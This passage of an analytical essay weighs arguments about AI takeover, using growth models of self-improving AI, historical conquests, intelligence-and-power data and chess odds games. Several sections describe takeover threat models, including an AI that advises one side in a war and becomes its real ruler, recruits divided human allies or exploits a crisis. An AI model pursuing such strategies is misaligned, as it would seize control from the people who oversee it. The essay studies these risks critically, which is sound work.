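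If the first cycle takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, all the cycles fit into four years. But if the cycles take one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total has no limit, so there is no singularity. There is also no singularity if every cycle takes at least a week, however much each one achieves.

Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each cycle adds the square of the current level. Capability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes 3 million after the fourth cycle, which takes two years at six months a cycle. This growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity in three months, before the first new system was finished. Some continuous equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, also give faster-than-exponential growth without a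 singularity.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that automation would speed up growth until generation times could get no shorter, after which growth would continue at a fast but steady percentage rate and finally level off. This offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a takeover, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

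His result also makes warning signs harder to interpret. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would never reach a singularity if the pattern continued, even though it looks like the start of one. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on what happens at levels of capability that nobody has yet observed.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect slower growth: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical constraints such as limited energy restrict growth, and huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller gains in performance.

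One of his examples of ideas becoming harder to find is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research on chips became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more labour and money. This undermines Bostrom's argument for a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, because he assumed that past progress had come from roughly constant effort.

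But the same history does not rule out an explosion. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. In Jones's model, this implies that λ is about five times β. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up even as new ideas became harder to find. A lack of factories might still have stalled it, so bottlenecks are a more serious objection than the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

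Thorstad's evidence about performance depends on the scale used to measure it. He cites a finding that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear growth in Elo chess ratings. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score a hundred times as much. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so the chess record cannot show whether intelligence itself has grown slowly or fast.

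Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis make a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defines the hypothesis as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. This claim doesn't require infinite growth or a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person, so it needs less extraordinary evidence.

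### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects both extremes in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps with a task, given everything else the task needs. He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints from people and their institutions, and physical law. He expects these to limit AI heavily at first, but he also expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by inventing faster experiments, though not around physical law.

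Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if at most a tenth of current research time is impossible to shorten, and clinical trials alone take up about half the time needed to develop a typical drug. Amodei answers that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and that trials of better drugs would show results sooner. This is reasonable, but the tenfold figure is still an informed guess. He also has in mind research that people want to succeed, and an AI working against people would face more of the human constraints he lists.

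### Would it pay to take everything?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks whether an AI far more powerful than people, and indifferent to their welfare, would gain by taking everything they have.

In the economist Thompson's first model, an AI wants zinc for making paperclips, and people own the zinc. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and nobody responds, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and people punish it. It therefore buys the zinc if people can credibly threaten to punish theft. Thompson then removes people's defences one by one. If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, they leave when it takes too much. If they have nowhere to go, the AI still profits from leaving them enough to keep producing.

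Suppose people mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year but would stop for good if the AI took it all. An AI that took 40 tonnes a year would have more zinc by the third year than one that seized 100 tonnes at once. An AI that cared only about the present would seize everything. Even then, Thompson argues, people could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless the AI paid in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and it cares little about the future.

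The argument works only while people produce something that the AI cannot get more cheaply without them. Once robots can mine zinc for less than it costs to feed a miner, the AI no longer gains by keeping miners alive. Until then, the AI has more reason to keep people alive than to leave them in control. The same would be true if it needed people to make repairs. Thompson also assumes that the AI is powerful.

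### From research to power

The growth models do not explain how an AI would get that power, because none includes an army, a police force or a government. They describe how quickly AI research improves and, in some cases, how that affects economic output. Even the step from research to output is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI improving rapidly at writing better algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but not much at other work. In a 2026 survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Persuading a general to change sides is much harder to practise than speeding up a program, because no automatic test can score the attempt.

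Faster research could help an AI or its owner by widening a lead. Suppose two companies double the efficiency of their AI every year, and one is six months ahead. Its AI is 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If automation makes research at both companies ten times as fast, six months is worth five years of progress at the old pace, and the leader's AI is 32 times as efficient. Ord cites this widening gap as a reason to expect a winner-take-all contest. But software that is 32 times as efficient does not give the leader 32 times as many soldiers or factories, and the rival might catch up by stealing the software.

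Thorstad argues that without a rapid intelligence explosion, forecasters need stronger arguments that one AI would outpace all its rivals and that it could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's report does too little to support the second claim.

However, some takeover scenarios do not depend on an explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and software could cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. At that rate, companies could afford the enormous workforce in Karnofsky's scenario even if r were below 1. The AIs would still have to turn their work into physical force, a step Karnofsky calls speculative.

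## Arguments from human history

The growth models leave out how anyone turns knowledge into power over others, but history has plenty of examples. Forecasters of a takeover point out that humans came to dominate the other apes and that a few hundred Spaniards brought down two empires. Sceptics answer that the cleverest people seldom run the country. All of these are arguments by analogy, so they depend on there being a good reason to expect the new case to turn out like the old one. Three steps help to check that reason:

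1. Name the feature that both cases share and that supposedly caused the outcome.
2. List the differences that could stop it from having the same effect in the new case.
3. Look for cases that had the feature but not the outcome.

Suppose a town closes its high street to cars and the shops take more money. A second town wants to do the same. Both would then have a street without traffic, but the first town may have a railway station beside its shops, while people in the second can reach theirs only by car. And if takings fell in five of eight other towns that closed a street, a closure isn't enough by itself to raise them. People often don't check other towns, because the ones where a closure didn't help do not make the news.

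### Humans and other apes

Human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains and consist of the same kinds of cells, yet humans decide where chimpanzees may live. Many forecasters conclude that a modest difference in brains determines which species is in charge, and that machines modestly smarter than people would therefore end up in charge of people.

The timing does not fit this simple version. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has had a brain of about the present size for most of that time, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that they gained power by accumulating culture while their innate intelligence stayed much the same. This goes too far, since people without farms or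 cities still used fire, hunted mammoths and crossed the sea to Australia. But they reached Australia more than 200,000 years after the species appeared, and Neanderthals, whose brains were just as large, died out.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case that human success depends on culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared in a particular way. The explorers ate it without following the full method and grew weaker. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were no less intelligent than their hosts, but they lacked the knowledge of how to prepare nardoo that the Yandruwandha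 had learned from earlier generations.

Henrich also compares two imaginary groups. In the first, each person has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, but only one friend to learn from. In the second, the chance is 0.1 per cent, but everyone has ten friends. Learning from a friend who has the invention works half the time. If p is the chance of inventing it alone and n is the number of friends, the share of people who end up with it, x, settles where:

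x = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − x/2)^n

x is 18 per cent for the first group and 99.9 per cent for the second, although the second group's members are a hundred times worse at inventing. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how a well-connected group can overtake a much cleverer one.

Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's accumulated discoveries and from the banks, shops and telephones that let him deal with other people. On this view, an AI that was only as intelligent as one human, and had no access to these discoveries and services, would achieve about as much as Alice.

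### What toddlers and chimpanzees can do

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans start out better at thinking in general or mainly better at learning from each other. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following a person's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do.

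On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right, and the two ape species between 33 and 36 per cent. The chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities together and at using a stick. If humans had more of every mental ability, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

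The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about adults. First, humans ran all the tests, so the children were learning from their own species and the apes from another, although the apes had grown up in close contact with people. Second, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this largely to what children learn from the people around them, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of that learning from the effect of later brain development.

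High scores on such tests do not bring dominance either. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens did about as well as great apes on a similar set of tasks, with brains less than a twentieth of the size, but neither group controls much of the world.

These findings qualify the ape analogy but don't refute it. A talent for learning from others is also a product of the brain, so a modest difference in brains may still have started humanity's rise to dominance. But it had to be the right kind of difference, and its effects took a very long time to build up.

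### What an AI would inherit

An AI could skip most of that wait, because people have already written down much of what they know. But Grace notes that people also learn by copying habits and working alongside others, and that a factory embodies knowledge that even its owner may be unable to put into words. An AI that could learn only from the internet might be in the position of Burke and Wills, who knew about the food but not every step in preparing it. If companies let AIs work in factories and laboratories, though, the AIs could learn much of this unwritten knowledge the way people do.

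AIs might also be much better than people at passing on what they learn, since copies can share it directly. Suppose each of 10,000 AIs has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a discovery, and the others can copy it perfectly. If their chances are independent, the probability that they all fail is about 1 in 22,000, so the whole group will almost certainly end up with the discovery. But identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes, and 10,000 attempts may be worth little more than one if they all share a blind spot.

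Copying a finished program is also easier than combining what thousands of copies have learned separately. If one copy has learned to repair turbines and another to negotiate contracts, averaging the changes in their programs may damage both skills. The copies can instead write and read each other's notes, as people do, but much faster. So AIs could have a strong cultural advantage even if they can't merge memories.

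The comparison with apes also fails because people can use most of what AIs discover, whereas chimpanzees could never read human books or use human tools. Grace expects AI systems to sell their work into the same economy as everyone else, much as households do, instead of building a private stock of technology. If people own the AIs, the owners also collect the money. She adds that a future AI should be matched against a person using the best AI tools of the time, who will be far more capable than a person today.

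People could still lose this advantage if they stopped understanding the discoveries, or if AIs kept the important ones to themselves. Apes could never inspect early humans' messages or decide which humans could have fire, but people can do the equivalent with AIs as long as they control the computers.

### Chief executives and politicians

If intelligence readily turned into power, the most powerful people should be among the most intelligent. Sweden has unusually good data on this, because for decades nearly all its young men took a two-day military assessment at about age 18. It included a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and an interview in which a psychologist judged qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

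*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the results for 1.3 million men to their later careers. About 26,000 of them became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company, with assets of more than about $1.3 billion, had scored higher than 83 per cent of the population on the cognitive test and 92 per cent in the interview, and was taller than 74 per cent. An extra centimetre of height predicted becoming a chief executive about as strongly as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

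With all three traits combined, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent. But more than a hundred times as many men had a better combination than that and worked as managers, yet never became chief executive of a large company. These chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and almost 10 times as much after the researchers adjusted for the three traits. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but are not enough.

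Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests and found that male mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations (about 10 IQ points) above the average man, and male members of parliament 0.84 (about 13 points). Family background does not explain most of this, because elected politicians also scored well above their brothers. Scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament. But doctors scored higher than any of these groups, and academic economists and political scientists also outscored the mayors.

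Grace cites American evidence that supports the same conclusion. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but does not give them control over others.

So among people, intelligence helps somewhat, but other things matter more. This tells us little about a much larger gap in intelligence, because human scores cover such a narrow range. Suppose each extra 15 IQ points doubled a man's chance of running a large company. If the pattern continued, a man 150 points above average (an IQ of 250, which has no agreed meaning) would have about a thousand times the usual chance. If the benefit stopped at 45 points above average, he would have only eight times the usual chance. The Swedish data could not distinguish these possibilities, because hardly anyone scores more than 45 points above average.

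Grace disputes that humans are all so alike. In chess, for instance, machines took about four decades to get from amateur level to world champion, which is good evidence that human skill at particular tasks varies widely. But the best players have the same kind of brain as everyone else, plus years of practice, so the range of skill need not match the range of possible minds.

A village where everyone can lift between 40 and 100 kilograms probably does not choose its mayor by strength. Nobody could predict from this alone what would happen if one villager owned a crane. The crane might make its owner rich, but it still wouldn't get them elected mayor.

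The Swedish figures leave out other advantages that an AI might have. For example, an AI could run copies of itself in every company at once, while a brilliant manager can work for only a few. The military test also covers less than forecasters mean by intelligence, which usually includes the ability to persuade and negotiate. The psychologists' interview came closer to judging that ability, so the finding that chief executives stand out most in the interview may support the forecasters.

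However, Sweden's executives and politicians gained power by persuading boards, parties and voters to give it to them. An AI that relied on the same institutions would need their trust too. The register studies are therefore more relevant to takeovers in which people hand over control than to those in which an AI seizes it.

### Three conquests

Grace also asks why corporations have not taken over the world, since they pursue goals of their own and can do things that no individual can. One corporation, the British East India Company, did take over India. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides. By 1803 the company had an army of about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and within a few more decades it dominated the subcontinent. The British government later took control of India from the company.

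In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, bases a more general argument on three earlier conquests. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro led Spanish expeditions in the Americas, and Afonso de Albuquerque commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own force | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | 168 soldiers | Usually about 1,000 men |
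| Target | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | The Inca Empire, which was larger | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Local help | Between 80,000 and 200,000 warriors at the final siege | Inca generals and puppet rulers | Local allies in many campaigns |
| Epidemic or civil war | Smallpox | Both | Neither |
| Time | Landed in 1519 and took the capital in 1521 | Arrived in 1532, with Spanish control complete in 1572 | Took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515 |

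Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then marched back to the coast to fight a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. When the capital rose against him, he fought his way out with heavy losses and took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs. He returned the next year with a huge allied army. Pizarro invited the Inca emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months before killing him.

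Kokotajlo does not think technology can explain all this. Steel, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder ran short. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso sometimes faced enemies with more cannons than he had. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had equipped and trained them and then gone home. He suggests that the rest of the explanation is the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports around Africa.

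In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he was answering people whose model of military takeover was too simple. In that model, a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. He concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly with few resources, little knowledge of the place and only a moderate lead. He imagines an AI that advises one group of humans in a war against others and gradually becomes the real ruler of the winning side. He adds that the conquistadors won while fighting among themselves, so rivalry between AIs might not protect people.

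The argument works well against the simple model, because conquerors can use the resources of the people they conquer and so need not bring a majority of the world's power with them. But Kokotajlo also says that if the invaders had no special cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI would then need less. That holds only if an AI would also have whatever did cause their success. If they won because of an epidemic, their victory gives less reason to expect that an AI without one would succeed.

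### Disease, allies and civil war

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking power. In the Andes, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. In a reply to the AI Impacts post, Matthew Barnett argues that disease contributed more to the Spanish conquests than technology or strategy did. He points to Africa, where people already had immunity to Eurasian diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

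Kokotajlo first accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but he withdrew that concession after reading three long histories of the subject. His best evidence is Afonso, who won without an epidemic. But Afonso took ports, not whole empires as Cortés and Pizarro did. Where disease did not help them, Europeans of this period mostly held coastal forts.

It is hard to say how much an epidemic weakens an empire, because the effect depends on who dies as well as how many. If an empire outnumbers its invaders by ten thousand to one and an epidemic kills half its population, the survivors still outnumber the invaders by five thousand to one, so the deaths alone cannot explain a defeat. But if the dead include the emperor, his heir and most of the generals, the survivors may be unable to act together, which would matter much more than the loss of numbers.

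The historian Matthew Restall puts more weight on allies. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that the familiar story of a few exceptional men leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. The Tlaxcalans had been at war with the Aztecs for generations and saw the Spaniards as useful partners in defeating them. Restall also says the conquest took much longer than people suppose. The last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697.

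Much of the evidence for the Spanish invaders' cunning comes from their own accounts. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, that Spanish letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike. The writers often also wanted rewards from the king, so they had reason to exaggerate their own role and play down their allies' role.

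The international relations scholar J. C. Sharman makes a related case about Asia and Africa in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He argues that Europeans in these centuries had no general military superiority over the great Asian powers. The Portuguese survived on the coast partly by deferring to local rulers, and they could control sea routes because most of the great Asian powers cared far more about land. Afonso's success therefore shows what a small force can do in an area that stronger powers neglect.

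The conquests are still relevant to AI, because an AI could also find allies among people who hated each other, and it might exploit a crisis or even cause one, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. But local rulers mattered so much because they were already deeply divided, which the Spaniards could exploit. Restall's account also weakens the claim that a moderate lead was enough, since the Aztecs had no iron, horses or ocean-going ships. Before he read the histories, Kokotajlo guessed in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that steel armour had mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave this exact order only a 20 per cent chance of being right. Restall singles out the steel sword. Either way, the Spaniards brought equipment that the Aztecs could not make.

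An AI would start out better placed than Cortés in one way and worse placed in another. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, while an AI trained on human writing would know its opponents very well. But Cortés arrived with his own soldiers and weapons, and more came by sea, whereas an AI would start out on computers that its opponents owned.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considers whether he chose three lucky winners and rejects the idea. He writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. In fact they had quite a few:

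| Expedition | Force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 men | Maya warriors killed about half of them, and he died of his wounds |
| Juan Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | About 200 men | Local fighters drove them off and fatally wounded him |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, south-eastern North America, 1526 | About 600 settlers | About 150 returned |
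| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland | Four reached Mexico, eight years later |
| Hernando de Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | About 600 men | About half survived, and they conquered nothing lasting |

Narváez, whom Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, had more men than Cortés, the same weapons and the same kind of experience, and he lost twice. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had learned how the Spaniards fought while working for them. The Mapuche adopted horses and stayed largely independent for about three centuries.

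Afonso failed too. At Calicut in 1510, the defenders wounded him badly and killed the officer who shared his command. He lost Goa within months of first capturing it and had to retake it. According to the AI Impacts post, he had completed his plan by 1513, but he failed to take Aden that year, where the ladders broke under his men's weight. Without Aden, he could not close the Red Sea to rival traders, and spices continued to reach Europe by that route.

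Several of the leaders who failed were bold, skilful and well armed, like those who succeeded, so these qualities cannot be sufficient for success. Studying only the successful expeditions would miss this. Most of the failures came where there was no rich central state to capture, no emperor to hold hostage and no large army of allies to join. This suggests that Cortés and Pizarro benefited from features of the empires they attacked as well as from their own strengths.

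Kokotajlo reasonably answers that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. Counting by target instead of by expedition gives two conquests out of two. Which count is more useful depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each expedition has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent expeditions have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Yucatán, for example, held out against several expeditions before the Spaniards conquered most of it in the 1540s. The count by expedition is therefore more useful for judging whether a particular AI would succeed, and the count by target for judging whether humanity would survive a long series of attempts.

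A fair base rate would need a list of attempts chosen without regard to how they ended. The Spanish Crown's licences for conquest would be a good start, because they were issued before the expeditions left. Pizarro, Ayllón, Narváez and de Soto all had one. Cortés had no licence to conquer Mexico, so a researcher would also have to add unlicensed expeditions from court records and ships' papers, including those that never became famous.

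The researcher would also have to define success in advance, such as holding the main city for twenty years, and record each side's numbers, weapons, allies, diseases and internal wars. Both steps are needed to compare how small forces with a moderate lead fared with and without an epidemic. Even a long list would contain fewer independent cases than it seemed to, since Pizarro copied Cortés and many men took part in several expeditions. Every attacker on the list would also be human, so the result's relevance to AI would still depend on whether human conquerors are the right reference class.

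## Chess against a stronger player with fewer pieces

Chess players can measure how far skill makes up for missing resources, at least on a chessboard. A strong player can give odds, which means starting without one of the pieces, and then play again with a different piece missing or against a different opponent. Historical conflicts can't be repeated this way, so nobody can test whether Cortés would still have won the siege of Tenochtitlan with fewer allies.

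Players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and the queen as nine, so each side starts with 39 points. Elo ratings measure skill, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much. To become a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, a player must at some point reach a rating of 2500 with FIDE, the international federation. The best programs are rated above 3500.

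### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023, titotal played odds games against the chess program Stockfish 14 and described them in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* He was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details because the amateur can expect to lose without knowing how.

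titotal put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at about 3550. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million.

| What Stockfish played without | Points at the start | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | Lost only 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | Won about half |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | Won 1 game in about 50 |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | Lost every game |

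He tried to avoid big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could. At queen odds he began with 30 per cent more material than Stockfish. Once both sides had lost their knights and bishops, he had 27 points to 18, which is 50 per cent more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. Rook odds were much harder because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so until then Stockfish was attacking him with almost equal forces.

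titotal concluded that some shortage of resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome. He added that a less intelligent AI under human control might therefore defeat a cleverer one that had escaped. But he admitted that his games said very little about how large the shortage would have to be in a real conflict.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that predicts a superintelligence's power stations would look familiar supports a similar view with arithmetic. It rates the chess program AlphaZero at about 3500 and values a pawn at about 200 rating points. Playing without its queen, which is worth nine pawns, would lower AlphaZero's rating to 1700, though the essay gives about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then beat it easily, scoring about 300 times as much.

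Extra material is worth more to a player who knows how to use it, but the sum assumes that a pawn is worth the same number of rating points to everyone. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess programs for many years, disagrees with that assumption in a passage that titotal quotes. He thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway.

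### The traps Stockfish never set

Several readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It looks for the move that does best against the best possible reply. Suppose it is losing and has two moves. One leads to a slow but certain defeat. The other loses at once to a reply that is hard to see, but wins if the opponent misses it. An amateur might miss that reply 70 per cent of the time, but Stockfish still plays the first move because its calculation assumes the opponent will find the reply.

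One reader compared this to an AI that never sends its nanomachine design to a laboratory, because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and would see what the design is for.

Stockfish might also have played badly because its developers had tuned it for ordinary games, in which both players start with all their pieces. The ordinary versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had this problem. According to the project's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), they got worse as more pieces were missing, and sometimes played as though absent bishops were still on the board.

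In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested the first explanation by having two versions of a chess program play the same opponent at queen odds. The ordinary version gets better at finding the opponent's best replies as it examines more positions. Joshi's version keeps searching for its own best moves but stops updating its forecast of the opponent's replies after a brief search, so the forecast still includes the kind of mistake a weaker player makes.

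| Positions examined per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 800 | 35 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 20,000 | 25 per cent | 82 per cent |

Beyond a certain point, more calculation made the ordinary search play worse, because it found the replies that defeated its own traps and stopped setting them. This strongly supports the readers' objection. titotal had still won easily after giving Stockfish more time, as one would expect from Joshi's result.

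### Leela without its queen

Leela's developers also trained versions for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that Leela played the training games without a knight, against a program that imitates strong human players. The trained version then played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 of 21 such games against grandmasters and lost 10.

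A version called LeelaQueenOdds starts without its queen. In March 2025, soon after the bots adopted Joshi's search, Kaufman estimated the rating a person would need on Lichess, a chess site, to break even with them in games of five minutes each plus three seconds a move. His estimates were about 2550 against a bot without its queen, 3050 without a rook and 3200 without a knight. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, was rated 3131 there, so Kaufman expected even him to lose a match against a bot without a knight.

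Between knight odds and queen odds, the handicap grows by six pawns and the rating a human needs to break even falls by 650 points, or about 110 points per pawn. The figure was 200 in the forum essay, and Leela's developers have used one as low as 70. titotal, whose Lichess rating in blitz (fast chess) was 1200, lost one game in ten to Stockfish at queen odds. By the Elo formula, he would score only about one point in 2,400 blitz games against LeelaQueenOdds. The formula is unreliable over such a wide gap, and he would do better with more time, but he would no longer be the favourite. One later reviewer of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* on LessWrong called its main result "severely undermined". Another noted that readers in 2023 had correctly predicted that someone could build such a program.

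The results surprised experts too. Kaufman wrote that ten years earlier, people would have thought an even blitz match with grandmasters at queen odds was a joke. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds in May 2025. Others in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games, without a win. Kaufman thought rook odds would give Nakamura a competitive match. Within two months Nakamura had lost that match too, by 9.5 to 4.5, and according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) he was surprised that the larger handicap had not helped him more.

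In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the results. With three minutes each, Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added one second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize. He lost more games than he won on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14. Kaufman then opened a second challenge, in which Leela plays without either knight, and expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

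### Ratings and clocks

These ratings are easy to misread because each organisation uses its own scale. Leela's performance in the queen-for-knight games equated to 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. The 2550 needed at queen odds is a Lichess rating, which Kaufman thought corresponded to a FIDE rating between 2300 and 2400. A typical grandmaster should therefore still beat LeelaQueenOdds at that speed, as the forum essay predicted, but by far less than 300 to 1.

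Fast games also favour the machine. Leela spends only a second or two on each move, so a longer game mainly gives the human more time to think. The chess programmer Christopher Whittington complained that blitz results prove nothing, since anyone can overlook something obvious in three minutes. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Kaufman replied that slower games would lower Leela's performance by several hundred points. He also conceded that people who lose at full queen odds have usually made a fairly obvious blunder.

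A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 gives the best measure of how much longer games help the human player. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Leela ran on a home computer, played up to twelve games at once and still moved at blitz speed. At rook odds it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average FIDE rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts its performance rating at 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz against some of the world's top 50 players. It also estimates that in slow games a person needs a FIDE rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

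Extra time removes much of Leela's advantage, but a strong amateur with an extra rook and an afternoon to think can still expect to lose. In Jerusalem, nobody won without scoring at least 97 per cent for accuracy, which measures how closely a player's moves match Stockfish's standard, and some people lost despite scoring above 90 per cent. When Leela played without its two knights, however, it performed at a rating of only 1743, well below what its faster games had suggested. It played just five such games, and three were against children who were probably better than their ratings.

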